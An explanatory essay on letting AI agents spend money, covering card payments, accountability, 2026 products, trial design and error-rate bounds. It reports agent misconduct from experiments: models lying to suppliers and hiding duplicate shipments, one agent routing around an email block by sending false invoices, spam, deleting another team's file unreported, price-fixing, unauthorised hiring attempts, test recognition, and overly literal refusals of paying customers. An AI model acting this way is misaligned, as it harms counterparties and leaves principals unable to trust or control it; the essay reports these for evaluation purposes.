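# Giving AI Agents Authority to Spend Money While Keeping Them Useful and Accountable

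## What changes when an AI agent can spend money

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to take actions through tools and accounts, as well as to produce text. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and its provider is the company that supplies it. If someone asks ChatGPT to buy running shoes, that person is the principal and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is the provider. Spending authority is the power to commit the principal's money, within any limits the principal or provider sets.

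Most people first encountered AI models as chatbots. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, distinguishes agents from chatbots by their ability to act. A chatbot can help draft an email, while an agent can in theory read the incoming message, work out a reply and send it.

Shopping divides in the same way. A chatbot asked for wireless headphones under $150 returns some names and links. If the suggestion is poor, the shopper loses a few minutes, because they still have to open the shop's page, look at the product and enter a card number, and can stop at any point. An agent with spending authority places the order, so a mistake results in a charge on the shopper's card and a parcel in the post. The headphones example comes from Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, in a June 2026 interview for *Visa thinks it's a great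 idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026). He thought most people were already comfortable with AI helping them find things, but that letting it buy them "just requires a whole different level of trust". In September, Sataua (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* that most consumers say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money.

### How a card payment works

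Most of the current products pay by card, so they inherit the card system's rules. Leaving out some intermediaries, a payment goes like this:

1. The cardholder picks something and gives the merchant a card number, an expiry date and a security code.
2. The merchant, through its own bank or payment processor, asks for approval of the amount.
3. The card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries that request to the bank that issued the card.
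4. The issuing bank checks the account, looks for signs of fraud, and approves or declines. If it approves, the merchant gets its money later and the bank bills the cardholder.
5. If something has gone wrong, the cardholder disputes the charge with the issuing bank, which can take the money back from the merchant's side through the network. This is a chargeback, and the merchant can contest it with evidence.

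Nobody in the payment chain knows what the cardholder wanted. The bank can check whether the card is real and whether the right person seems to be using it, and the merchant can check whether the payment went through. Both treat payment as proof that the cardholder wanted the purchase, which is reasonable when a person has just looked at a basket and pressed a button. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and founder of Integria AI, argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026) that payments assume a human decides at the moment of payment, and that this assumption no longer holds when an agent pays on a general instruction.

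Her example is a family holiday with a $5,000 budget. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's own agent, which has dropped the checked bags without mentioning it. The family authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered, so the usual grounds for a dispute are weak.

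Visa knows about the gap. Forestell told Ortutay and Sweet that Visa would judge disputes over agent purchases by the same essential questions as any other dispute: did the consumer really intend to buy, and did the merchant process the sale correctly? He said the awkward case is when both answers are yes but "something happened in the middle that caused a problem". Visa is changing the data it captures with each payment to deal with that case. Better data would help establish what went wrong, but somebody would still have to decide who pays for the problem.

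### Three complaints about black boxes

People who distrust AI agents that can spend money may call them unaccountable black boxes. The phrase combines three complaints: nobody can see why the agent acted, nobody can limit what it does, and nobody is held responsible for the result. Fixing one of these problems can leave the other two unsolved.

The first problem is the legibility of the agent's reasons. Legibility is the degree to which an outsider can establish what an agent did, under what authority and why. Even if a provider solved this completely, so that the principal could look up every page the agent read and the true reason for every choice, an agent with an unrestricted card could still empty the account. The principal would know how it happened but would have no claim on anyone for the money.

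An owner can cap an AI agent's spending without understanding how the agent works. If the owner puts $200 in a prepaid wallet and gives the agent access to no other money, it can spend at most $200. But if the agent spends that money on the wrong thing, the owner still won't know why and may not find anyone willing to refund it.

A generous refund policy, by contrast, shifts losses to someone else without making the agent's reasons any clearer or limiting the size of its next order. A provider could promise to refund any purchase the principal did not want, no questions asked. Partial versions of this already exist. Muse, Meta's personal agent, can pay through Link, a digital wallet built by the payments company Stripe, and *Introducing Muse* (2026) lists free coverage for damaged or lost items, price drops and returns on eligible purchases.

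Wagman's holiday shows that resolving some of these complaints can leave another unresolved. The agent stayed within budget, and the airline, the hotel and the card network could all have kept perfect records. The family is still stuck, because no rule settles whether the loss belongs to them for a vague instruction, to the provider for a model that misread it, or to the airline whose agent got the better of theirs. A buyer who hears a vendor call an agent "accountable" should therefore ask which of the three complaints the vendor has dealt with, since a detailed log, probably the easiest thing to sell, deals with at most one.

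### Measuring usefulness

The remedies also burden the principal in different ways. A log interrupts nobody, a low spending cap blocks some purchases the principal would have wanted, and a request for approval takes the principal's time. These burdens are easier to compare if they can be counted.

*Tasks finished* is the share of assigned tasks that end with what the principal asked for. An order for the wrong size counts as a failure even though the agent spent money, and so does a correct order that the bank declines. *Time saved* is the time the principal would have spent doing the job alone, minus the time spent instructing the agent, approving its requests, checking the result and undoing mistakes. *Interruptions per task* is the number of times the agent stops and waits for the principal.

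The third measure matters more for some purchases than for others, as two hypothetical cases show. Suppose choosing a birthday present takes 40 minutes by hand, while briefing an agent takes three and reviewing its proposed order takes one. The agent saves 37 minutes without the approval step and 36 with it. Now suppose reordering nappies takes two minutes by hand, and the agent does it on a standing instruction. The same one-minute approval cuts the saving from two minutes to one. Approval removes under 3% of the time saved in the first case and half of it in the second. These figures leave out the delay while the agent waits for approval. An agent that finds a cheap fare at three in the morning may lose it because the person who must approve it is asleep.

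*OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes LifeVal, a test that OpenAI introduced in November 2026 for everyday jobs such as booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists. On this test, OpenAI reported that its newer GPT-6.2 Sol model handles the harder everyday tasks at about a seventh of the cost of GPT-6 Astra. This cost affects whether a cheap subscription can support an agent at all. A principal deciding how much to delegate would also want to know how often the agent has to stop and ask, which cost per task does not measure.

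### What current products allow

OpenAI's earlier attempt at purchases, Instant Checkout, launched in September 2025 and let users buy things inside a ChatGPT conversation. Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the buyer saves a payment method in ChatGPT, OpenAI passes single-use payment details to the merchant or its payment processor, and the merchant handles the charge like any other. Fortune (2025) reported at the launch that users had to agree explicitly to each step. OpenAI retired the feature in March 2026. Ortutay and Sweet say it failed because it made errors and because few merchants adopted it, since OpenAI charged them 4% of each sale. Neither reason has much to do with the approvals, so the failure of Instant Checkout is poor evidence on whether shoppers mind being asked to approve each step.

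ChatGPT Wallet followed on 13 November 2026, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It works with Dots, OpenAI's always-on personal agents, which have their own cloud computers and keep working on a task between conversations. The user adds a card once. When a Dot is ready to buy, the user sees the items, the total and the chosen card, and approves with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*). The card network issues a payment token only after the user approves. The token replaces the real card and has its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real details. The approval also records what the user allowed the agent to buy, and the card's existing protections still apply to eligible disputes, such as one over a defective item.

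The agent receives the token only after the user approves the purchase, so it has nothing from Wallet to spend while it is browsing, and a malicious website cannot extract a card number the agent never had. The token does not prevent a bad purchase if the user approves it without checking it carefully.

OpenAI intends this arrangement to be temporary. It expects users eventually to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent", according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026). Users would set spending limits, purchase categories or time periods in advance and approve them once, with stronger safeguards, and the agent would buy within those limits.

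OpenAI has expanded access to Wallet since its launch, when it was limited to US adults with eligible US-issued cards and a ChatGPT Pro subscription, which starts at $100 a month. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI brought Dots to the $20-a-month Plus plan worldwide. Keverenge's *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026) reports that Plus subscribers in the US can now pay through Wallet too, but must still approve every purchase. Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026) says that Wallet works only in the US and only on supported sites, and that Dots are reaching Plus accounts gradually. So a Plus subscriber in London may have a Dot that can watch for a price drop but cannot check out through Wallet.

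Meta launched Muse free of charge in the US on 8 September 2026 and in the UK in November. Muse also requires separate approval for each purchase, even if the shopper has already connected the store and saved a way to pay, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). A separate service holds the payment credentials. More than a million businesses accept Link directly, and for others Stripe issues Muse a single-use virtual card that works only for the approved purchase.

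Meta is less strict about the rest of what Muse does. A separate component called Sentinel allows each proposed action, blocks it or sends it to the user. Lower-risk tasks go ahead under permission the user has already given because Meta's executives worry that people who have to approve every small action will start to approve by reflex, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta evidently thinks a purchase is important enough to justify interrupting the user.

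Other designs depend more on limits the user sets beforehand. The partnership Visa and OpenAI announced in June 2026 is supposed to let users set spending caps, restrict the agent to certain merchants and decide when it must ask, while Visa handles fraud detection, chargebacks and refunds. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* mentions invoices and coding agents that buy their own computing power as possible later uses, and reports that the two companies did not yet know what users would see. ChatGPT Wallet, which arrived five months later, is much more cautious than that plan.

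PayBox is the loosest of these products. The payments company MoonPay unveiled it in July 2026 as a wallet that connects to ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. The user adds money from a bank account or in cryptocurrency, and the agent can then spend it at any merchant set up to deal with agents. Roberts (2026), in *MoonPay to launch universal AI shopping wallet*, compares this to carrying a purse. Users can limit purchases to under $100 or require a notice before each one, but both settings are optional. At launch, it was unclear how PayBox would respond to a mistaken or fraudulent purchase. Judged against the three complaints, PayBox limits losses fairly well but leaves open who is responsible for them.

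An agent needs permission from the businesses it deals with as well as from its principal. Amazon stops agents from buying on its site, United Airlines has said it will block them from booking tickets, and Constantin says the bank JPMorgan and the brokerage Schwab are also blocking them. Even a merchant that wants the sale may lose it, because fraud systems can wrongly flag an agent's order. These failures reduce the number of tasks an agent finishes, as its own bad choices do, and the principal can't fix them by granting more spending authority.

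### Whether people should approve every purchase

Wallet and Muse both require approval for each purchase, a rule that Wagman thinks will not and should not last. An agent that works this way is, she writes, "a faster checkout button, not an agent". She wants to replace the approval with a mandate, a structured record of what the principal asked for, including priorities and trade-offs as well as a price limit. Signed mandates already exist in simpler forms. She also wants a rule, set in advance, on who bears a loss, and a duty on the agent's provider to put the user's interests ahead of those of any merchant that pays the provider.

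Forestell expects the same shift, through habit more than argument. He thinks most agents will at first send a notification and wait for approval. "Now, imagine you do that a thousand times," he told Ortutay and Sweet. In his scenario, the agent would then ask whether you want it to stop checking.

The case for keeping the approval step is that it is the last point at which a person decides anything. GeekRadar gives the example of shoes in the wrong size at the right price. A spending limit would not catch the mistake because the total is plausible, but a shopper who glances at the order might, and editing the basket is easier than returning the shoes a day later. *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (Newsroom America, 2026) quotes Sherri Haymond, Mastercard's head of digital commercialisation, as saying at Wallet's launch that an agent's purchase "should strengthen,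 not bypass, the trust built into payments". Mastercard has an obvious interest in the matter, but so does Wagman, who runs an AI company.

The checkout-button line seems unfair to agents that do a lot of work before they ask. In the birthday-present example, nearly all of the saving comes from searching and comparing, and requiring approval doesn't remove it. She is much closer to right about nappies, or about a firm with hundreds of small invoices. Much of the disagreement may come from people having different purchases in mind.

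Her own holiday is a harder test for both sides. If the family had approved each booking, they would probably have noticed the wrong weekend, provided the screen showed the dates. They could more easily have missed the hotel's distance from the beach, or the loss of a baggage allowance during a negotiation they never saw. People can only catch errors that appear on the approval screen, and only if they look carefully. Finding out how often they do requires experiments.

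The tap on the phone gives a person the chance to catch a mistake, but it also creates evidence that the cardholder agreed to the purchase. That evidence is useful to the merchant and the bank however carefully the person checked. Someone who is half asleep and approves the wrong shoes with a fingerprint gets little protection from the approval and may have made a later dispute harder to win.

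## Testing the agent and deciding how much to entrust to it

A shopper who approves orders without paying much attention is much safer if the agent rarely proposes wrong ones. Anyone about to give an agent spending authority therefore needs an estimate of how often that particular agent spends wrongly, preferably before it can spend anything.

### Deciding what counts as an error

The tester should write the list of errors before the trial, because almost any purchase is easy to justify afterwards. For household shopping, the list might include the wrong item or size, the wrong date, a duplicate order and a price well above the going rate. It should also include overreach, meaning any action beyond the task the principal set, even if the agent had technical permission for it. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, used a similar definition when it measured cheating by AI models,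 counting any action outside the permitted scope or against an explicit rule. A second model searched the transcripts for such actions, and because it may miss some, AISI treats its rates as lower bounds. A principal who has a model check the trial purchases also gets a lower bound on the error rate, so for a few hundred orders it is probably worth having a person check them instead.

Missed purchases need a separate count, since an agent that never buys anything never buys the wrong thing.

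The trial should also use the principal's own tasks, because a high general ranking is weak evidence that an agent can do a particular person's shopping. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real work from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two in the title, which lead Epoch's index of general capability.

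### A shop in an office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Anthropic ran the experiment with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems for safety. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, which staff called Claudius, could search the web, email a wholesaler, keep notes, change prices and message customers on the office chat service. Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves and, without telling Claudius, also played the wholesaler.

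Claudius lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a shop. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It gave discount codes to anyone who pressed for them. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, it announced the end of discounts, but brought them back within days. The shop's value fell most steeply because Claudius bought a lot of tungsten cubes to satisfy a craze among the staff, then sold them for less than it had paid.

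On 31 March, Claudius claimed to have discussed restocking with a person at Andon Labs who did not exist. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It then returned to normal, and Anthropic does not know what caused the episode. A tester who watched Claudius for only the first week or two might have seen nothing like this.

In the second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, Claudius ran on newer models (Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5) and had better tools. It could track customers and orders, always see what each item had cost, and collect payment before placing an order. It still had no access to a payment interface, so a person checked every purchase. The shop expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was making Claudius look up prices and delivery times before quoting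 them.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which had to approve its financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. Cash was a poor check on Claudius because both ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same blind spots. Neither saw a problem when an engineer proposed fixing a price now for onions to be bought in January, and a staff member had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Claudius also tried to hire a staff member as a security guard at $10 an hour, which was well below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to hire anyone.

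Anthropic then lent the set-up to the *Wall Street Journal*, whose reporters had good reason to try to break it. According to Futurism, the agent started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish before going broke. The reporters also talked it into giving away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Andon Labs expanded the project into AI-run stores and cafés within a year, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, but the San Francisco store had no customers and was losing money fast when Slashdot's item appeared in September.

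### A simulated year

Running an office shop yields useful anecdotes but only one history per model, so Andon Labs compares models in a simulation, described in *Vending-Bench 2*. Each model starts with $500 and runs one vending machine for a simulated year, aiming to finish with the highest bank balance it can. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and pays a fee of $2 a day. The run ends early if it cannot pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or switch the goods, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds.

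In the September 2026 results, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average final balance, at $15,515. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol reached $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). These are large gains on the starting balance of $500, and the earlier Grok 4.3 finished with $35. The results still fall far short of good management. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times Astra's result.

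The final balance doesn't show how the model earned it. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda when it told a rival supplier that it paid $1.00, and the rival matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't been charged for and continued to sell stock it had promised to withdraw. In its notes, Grok 4.7 adopted a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up, which rules out slips of memory. The instructions probably encouraged this conduct, since they state at the start that only the bank balance counts. A real principal would have profited from the cheaper soda but might also have had to answer for the lie.

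In November Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in the vending-machine test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, relays Andon Labs' explanation that the model recognised the test and recalled details of the paper behind it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and complaints as exam questions, and placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. Recognising the test made this model look worse, but it could as easily make another look better if that model behaved well only when it detected a test. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a consensus report on AI safety research from a meeting in Singapore, list such awareness among the reasons safety tests are now hard to trust in practice. They also make validation before deployment one of ten principles for managing agents, so the advice is still to test, in situations as close to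 real use as possible.

### Real money and open-ended goals

Several groups went further in 2026 and gave agents bank accounts. The first trial in Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* lasted 24 hours. The agent started with $350, a working phone app with 61 users, and a computer with full administrator rights. It was told to grow the business as much as possible. It finished with 66 users, $250.50 and no new revenue.

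In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven agents $300 each, an unlocked computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. The agents earned nothing and spent about $360 of their combined $2,100 on real transactions. Most were idle for much of the time. The damage came from what two of them sent to strangers. When email providers blocked the agent running on Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, it switched to invoices and billed people more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices at once. Another agent collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and sent them spam.

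A $300 budget limits what an agent can pay out, but Qwen's invoices came to about 40 times that amount. Anyone testing an agent with a small budget should ask what else the agent can do in the principal's name, because requesting money, accepting terms and making promises can all create liabilities that don't appear in the balance.

*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest account of an Andon Labs experiment in which three models each started five businesses. Andon Labs published its own version on 5 December 2026. The models had $1,000 per business, a bank account, a debit card and no human help. Andon Labs banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money.

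| Model | Sales | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

The individual losses come from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, and the totals leave out the cost of running the models. Astra came first because it hardly traded. It spent $65 per business on advertising, declined to accept websites' terms of service, asked for human help 21 times and turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too literally. Fable made nearly all the sales, but it spent so much on advertising that its funeral-programme business, which made two sales, lost half its capital. Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do.

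The trial ran only five businesses per model over three days in the run-up to Christmas, which is too small a sample to rank the models. It does show why a principal should score both losses and sales. An agent can come first on losses alone by being the most cautious, or on sales alone by spending the most on advertising.

These experiments also set a much harder task than most principals have in mind. An agent that can't create a profitable company in 77 hours may still be able to pay the electricity bill reliably. The experiments are therefore more useful for identifying the kinds of errors agents make than for estimating how often a household agent would make them.

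### What cheating on tests says about spending

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating covers tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, at 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%. In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

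The title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, gives the reason a buyer might care, and it has some merit. No instruction to a spending agent fully captures what the principal wants, and an agent that exploits the gap in a storage task might do the same with money. Told to keep each order under $50, it could split a $90 order in two. A rate of 62.8% seems reason enough to keep an agent away from a bank card until somebody has tested it on purchases.

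A low rate is much less reassuring. Most bad purchases are honest mistakes, such as buying the wrong size or booking the wrong weekend, and an agent that never cheats can still make many of them. Gray Swan's average also gives each scenario equal weight, regardless of how often it comes up in a person's shopping, so 0.8% does not mean that one purchase in 125 will go wrong. The score also applies only to the model tested. In Andon Labs' tests, GPT-6 Astra never lied to suppliers, but GPT-6 Sol, from the same company and generation, did.

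### How much a clean record proves

An agent that gets all of its 300 trial purchases right could still have a true error rate above zero, because a fairly reliable agent will often produce a clean run. A short calculation gives the highest error rate that remains plausible.

Let p be the chance that any one purchase is wrong, independent of the others. The chance of n clean purchases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, because an agent with a higher error rate would produce such a clean record less than one time in twenty. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

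With 300 clean purchases the bound is 3/300, or 1%. With 60 it is 5%, and a bound of 0.1% takes 3,000.

Suppose the agent will make 40 purchases a month at $50 each, and that each error loses the full price. The expected loss is at most 40 × 0.01 × $50 = $20 a month. This is an average over many months. If the true error rate is 1%, about two months in three will have no errors, and the principal will lose $50 or more in each of the others. About one month in sixteen will have two or more errors.

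A few errors in the trial do not make the agent useless, but they raise the bound:

| Errors in 300 trial purchases | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Highest expected loss a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | $20 |
| 1 | 1.6% | $32 |
| 2 | 2.1% | $42 |
| 3 | 2.6% | $52 |

Requiring a perfect record rejects many good agents. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the rate the test is meant to rule out, completes 300 purchases without a mistake only 22% of the time. Testers may be tempted to fix something trivial after a failure and restart the count, which gives worse agents more chances to pass by luck. An agent with a 1% error rate has about a one in twenty chance of passing a single attempt, but about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The tester should keep the failed trials in the count unless the agent has really changed.

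The same arithmetic applies to published scores. Gray Swan ran each variant of its 25 scenarios five times, so each model had at least 125 runs. If a model had only 125, a score of 0.8% represents one bad run, which is compatible with a true rate of nearly 4%.

### When the bound fails

The calculation assumes that future purchases resemble those in the trial, but dishonest sellers deliberately break this assumption. If an agent fails on one unusual product page in a thousand, ordinary shopping will rarely reveal it, but a seller who finds the page can show it to every agent that visits. The error rate for that seller's customers is then close to 100%. In the second phase of Project Vend, for example, Claudius became reliable with customers who dealt in good faith but was still easy to fool when staff tried. No number of honest purchases can establish an upper limit on such failures, though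 a separate trial with planted traps can find some of the weaknesses behind them.

Updating the model also reduces an agent's past record to, at best, a hint about how it will behave. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing schemes in all six of its competitive games, while Opus 5.5 considered price-fixing about thirty times and rejected it each time. Opus 5.5 behaved better but made less money. Among the GPT models, lying to suppliers first appeared with GPT-6 Sol.

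Larger purchases put more money at risk and may also raise the error rate. Somebody who has tested the agent on 300 orders of household goods at $50 each knows little about how it would book a $5,000 family holiday like Wagman's, where far more can go wrong. Even if the 1% bound carried over, one such booking a month would add $50 to the expected monthly loss, more than all 40 small orders together, and the largest possible single loss would be 100 times as big.

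Purchases in a trial may also be less independent than they look. If the agent orders each of ten familiar products thirty times, it makes 300 purchases, but the trial amounts to closer to ten tests. The trial should include odd sizes, out-of-stock items, ambiguous requests and shops the agent has not used before, about as often as they come up in the principal's own shopping.

### Setting the size of the grant

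A principal can use this bound to choose a budget. If every error loses the full price, the expected monthly loss is at most the monthly budget times 3/n. A principal who can tolerate an expected loss of $20 a month should therefore set a monthly budget of no more than $20 × n/3, which is $400 after 60 error-free trials and $2,000 after 300. Whether $20 is reasonable depends on what the agent saves. If it saves ten minutes on each of 40 purchases a month, the principal saves more than six and a half hours, at an expected loss of about $3 per hour saved.

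Expected loss depends most on whether a purchase can be reversed. If the principal can return a wrong item and recover 80% of its price, the same error rate costs a fifth as much, and the budget could be five times larger for the same expected loss. With a nonrefundable ticket or a cryptocurrency transfer, the principal recovers nothing. The largest single loss needs its own limit, regardless of the average, because a household that can absorb twelve losses of $50 over a year may be unable to absorb one of $5,000. The usual limit is a cap on the worst-case loss.

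The number of actions also matters apart from its effect on the average. An agent working through the night can repeat a mistake dozens of times before anybody looks, so 40 purchases spread over a month are safer than 40 in an hour. The last factor is how clear the goal is. A tester can check whether an agent followed "Reorder these nappies when there are ten left", but "Make as much money as possible" has no right answer to check against, and the agents given that goal sent false invoices and spam. Clear rules still need sensible exceptions, as Astra's rejected customers showed.

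Firms face the same choice with more at stake. Oversight's *Where Should Finance Let AI Act First?* proposes setting an agent's authority by its confidence, the financial impact and how easily the firm can reverse the action. The agent would start with chores such as requesting a missing receipt, and people would stay in charge of material payments. Oversight sells the product it recommends, software for monitoring corporate spending, but its warning about confidence seems right, because a very confident model can still be wrong about a large payment and its confidence does not reduce the amount at stake. Testers should therefore rely on the measured error rate and give little weight to the agent's own estimate.

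### Widening authority in stages

A principal does not have to choose the final grant on the first day. As an example, the sequence below uses the $20 tolerance and 40 purchases a month of up to $50 each. A firm would use its own figures.

| Stage | What the agent may do | When to move up | When to move back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | Shop at a fake checkout that includes planted traps | It handles the traps and stays within the task | Not applicable |
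| Proposing | Fill the basket, while a person decides and pays | 60 checked proposals, none wrong | It fails a trap in a later rehearsal |
| Small sums | Buy returnable goods alone, up to $400 a month, and propose the rest | 300 checked orders in all, none wrong | Any overreach, or a change of model or tools |
| Wider authority | Buy returnable goods alone, up to $2,000 a month | A fresh trial for each new kind or size of purchase | The same, or errors that lift the bound above 1% |

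At the proposing stage, the principal loses nothing on a wrong order if they catch it, and most of the evidence costs almost nothing because the household needed the goods anyway. The reviewer should check each proposal against the written list, because approving one carelessly counts an unchecked purchase as "clean". Oversight suggests that firms also record how often people change the agent's recommendation and whether the process saves enough time to be worthwhile. In its early tests, the process saved about 15 minutes per risky transaction reviewed.

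Once the agent buys alone, somebody has to keep checking at least a sample of its orders. Otherwise the record of its performance stops growing, and the conditions for reducing its authority can never take effect. It also helps to write those conditions down in advance, because people tend to trust an agent more as they get used to it and can mistake their growing comfort for an improvement in the agent.

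The weak point of this plan is how long it takes. At 40 orders a month, checking 300 orders takes seven and a half months, and providers replace their models faster than that. GPT-6 Astra was new on Andon Labs' leaderboard in September 2026, and Gray Swan had a report on GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November. A household that restarts its count after every update may never reach the last stage. It could save old requests with the right answers and test each new model on them at a fake checkout, which might take an afternoon. The provider could also publish error rates for each version, since it can pool purchases from many thousands of users. If it asks for wide authority without publishing those rates, it leaves the principal to do the testing with their own money.

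### Whether to stop short of full autonomy

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that any such sequence should stop short of full autonomy. They rank systems by how much control people give the model. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which tool to use, and then how many steps to take. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code outside limits that a person set beforehand.

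They then consider how each level affects values such as safety, privacy and accuracy, and conclude that the more control people give up, the greater the risks to them. Models make errors that are hard to predict, and a system with more control can act on them in more ways, with fewer points at which a person might notice. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported a massive Soviet missile attack and people discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems. They see many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit in full autonomy, and favour agents that leave people some control.

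One objection is that this ranking measures the wrong thing, because a simple program with an unlimited credit card can do more financial damage than a fully autonomous agent with $200 in a prepaid wallet. The principal should therefore limit what the agent can reach and worry less about how it decides. This works as long as the limits hold and cover everything that matters. Bottleneck Labs gave Qwen $300 and an unlocked computer, a setup close to what Mitchell and her colleagues have in mind. When one route closed, the agent found another that the budget did not cover.

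A second reply is that human bookkeepers pay the wrong invoices too. After the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic remarked that an AI manager would not need to be perfect, only competitive with people at a lower cost in some cases. This is a fair standard for a routine job with a measured error rate. It is harder to apply across a whole economy, because human mistakes are mostly separate, and Anthropic itself raised the worry that many agents built on similar models could go wrong for similar reasons. A bad update could reach every firm that uses the model on the same afternoon.

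Another objection is that human control may be less effective than it sounds if the person approves everything by reflex. Mitchell and her colleagues could answer that this is a reason to design better controls. Still, adding a person to the process does not guarantee safety, and that person's error rate needs testing too.

This dispute matters much less for ordinary purchases than the paper's title suggests. An agent can reorder nappies or pay a few hundred invoices within limits somebody else has set, without being able to rewrite those limits. A ban would most affect principals who want to hand over a whole business with an open-ended goal, and in the 2026 trials with real bank accounts, no agent given that job made a profit.

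## Turning a request into limits that others can check

A household that has tested its agent may trust it with $2,000 a month but still assign the next job by typing a sentence into a phone. That sentence is little help to a shop or bank. To refuse a purchase the principal did not want, the shop or bank needs the principal's limits in a form its software can read, and some proof that the principal set them. A mandate can supply both the limits and the proof.

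Wagman's family trip is a good test for mandates because the agent stayed within its $5,000 budget and still booked the wrong trip. Wagman argues that authorizing an agent to spend does not authorize it to judge.

### The trip, field by field

Here is a mandate the family might have written, with invented details for two parents and two children.

| Field | The family's instruction | Can a machine check it? |
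|---|---|---|
| Amount | At most $5,000 in total, including taxes and baggage | Yes, if one party sees every payment |
| Dates | Fly out on Friday 9 July 2027, return on Sunday 18 July | Yes |
| Merchants | Either of two airlines, either of two hotel sites | Yes |
| Contents | One checked bag each, hotel within ten minutes' walk of the beach | Yes, once everyone agrees how to measure the walk |
| Refund terms | Free cancellation until 14 days before departure | Yes, if the merchant publishes its terms as data |
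| Priorities | A short walk matters more than a large room, and we want somewhere relaxing | The walk and room size, yes. "Relaxing" needs judgement |
| Questions | Ask before buying anything nonrefundable, or if something seems wrong | The refund rule, yes. "Seems wrong" needs judgement |

Wagman writes that, in practice, agent permissions still centre on price limits, timing and product details. The last two rows reflect what she wants mandates to add, and the rule about nonrefundable purchases is her own example.

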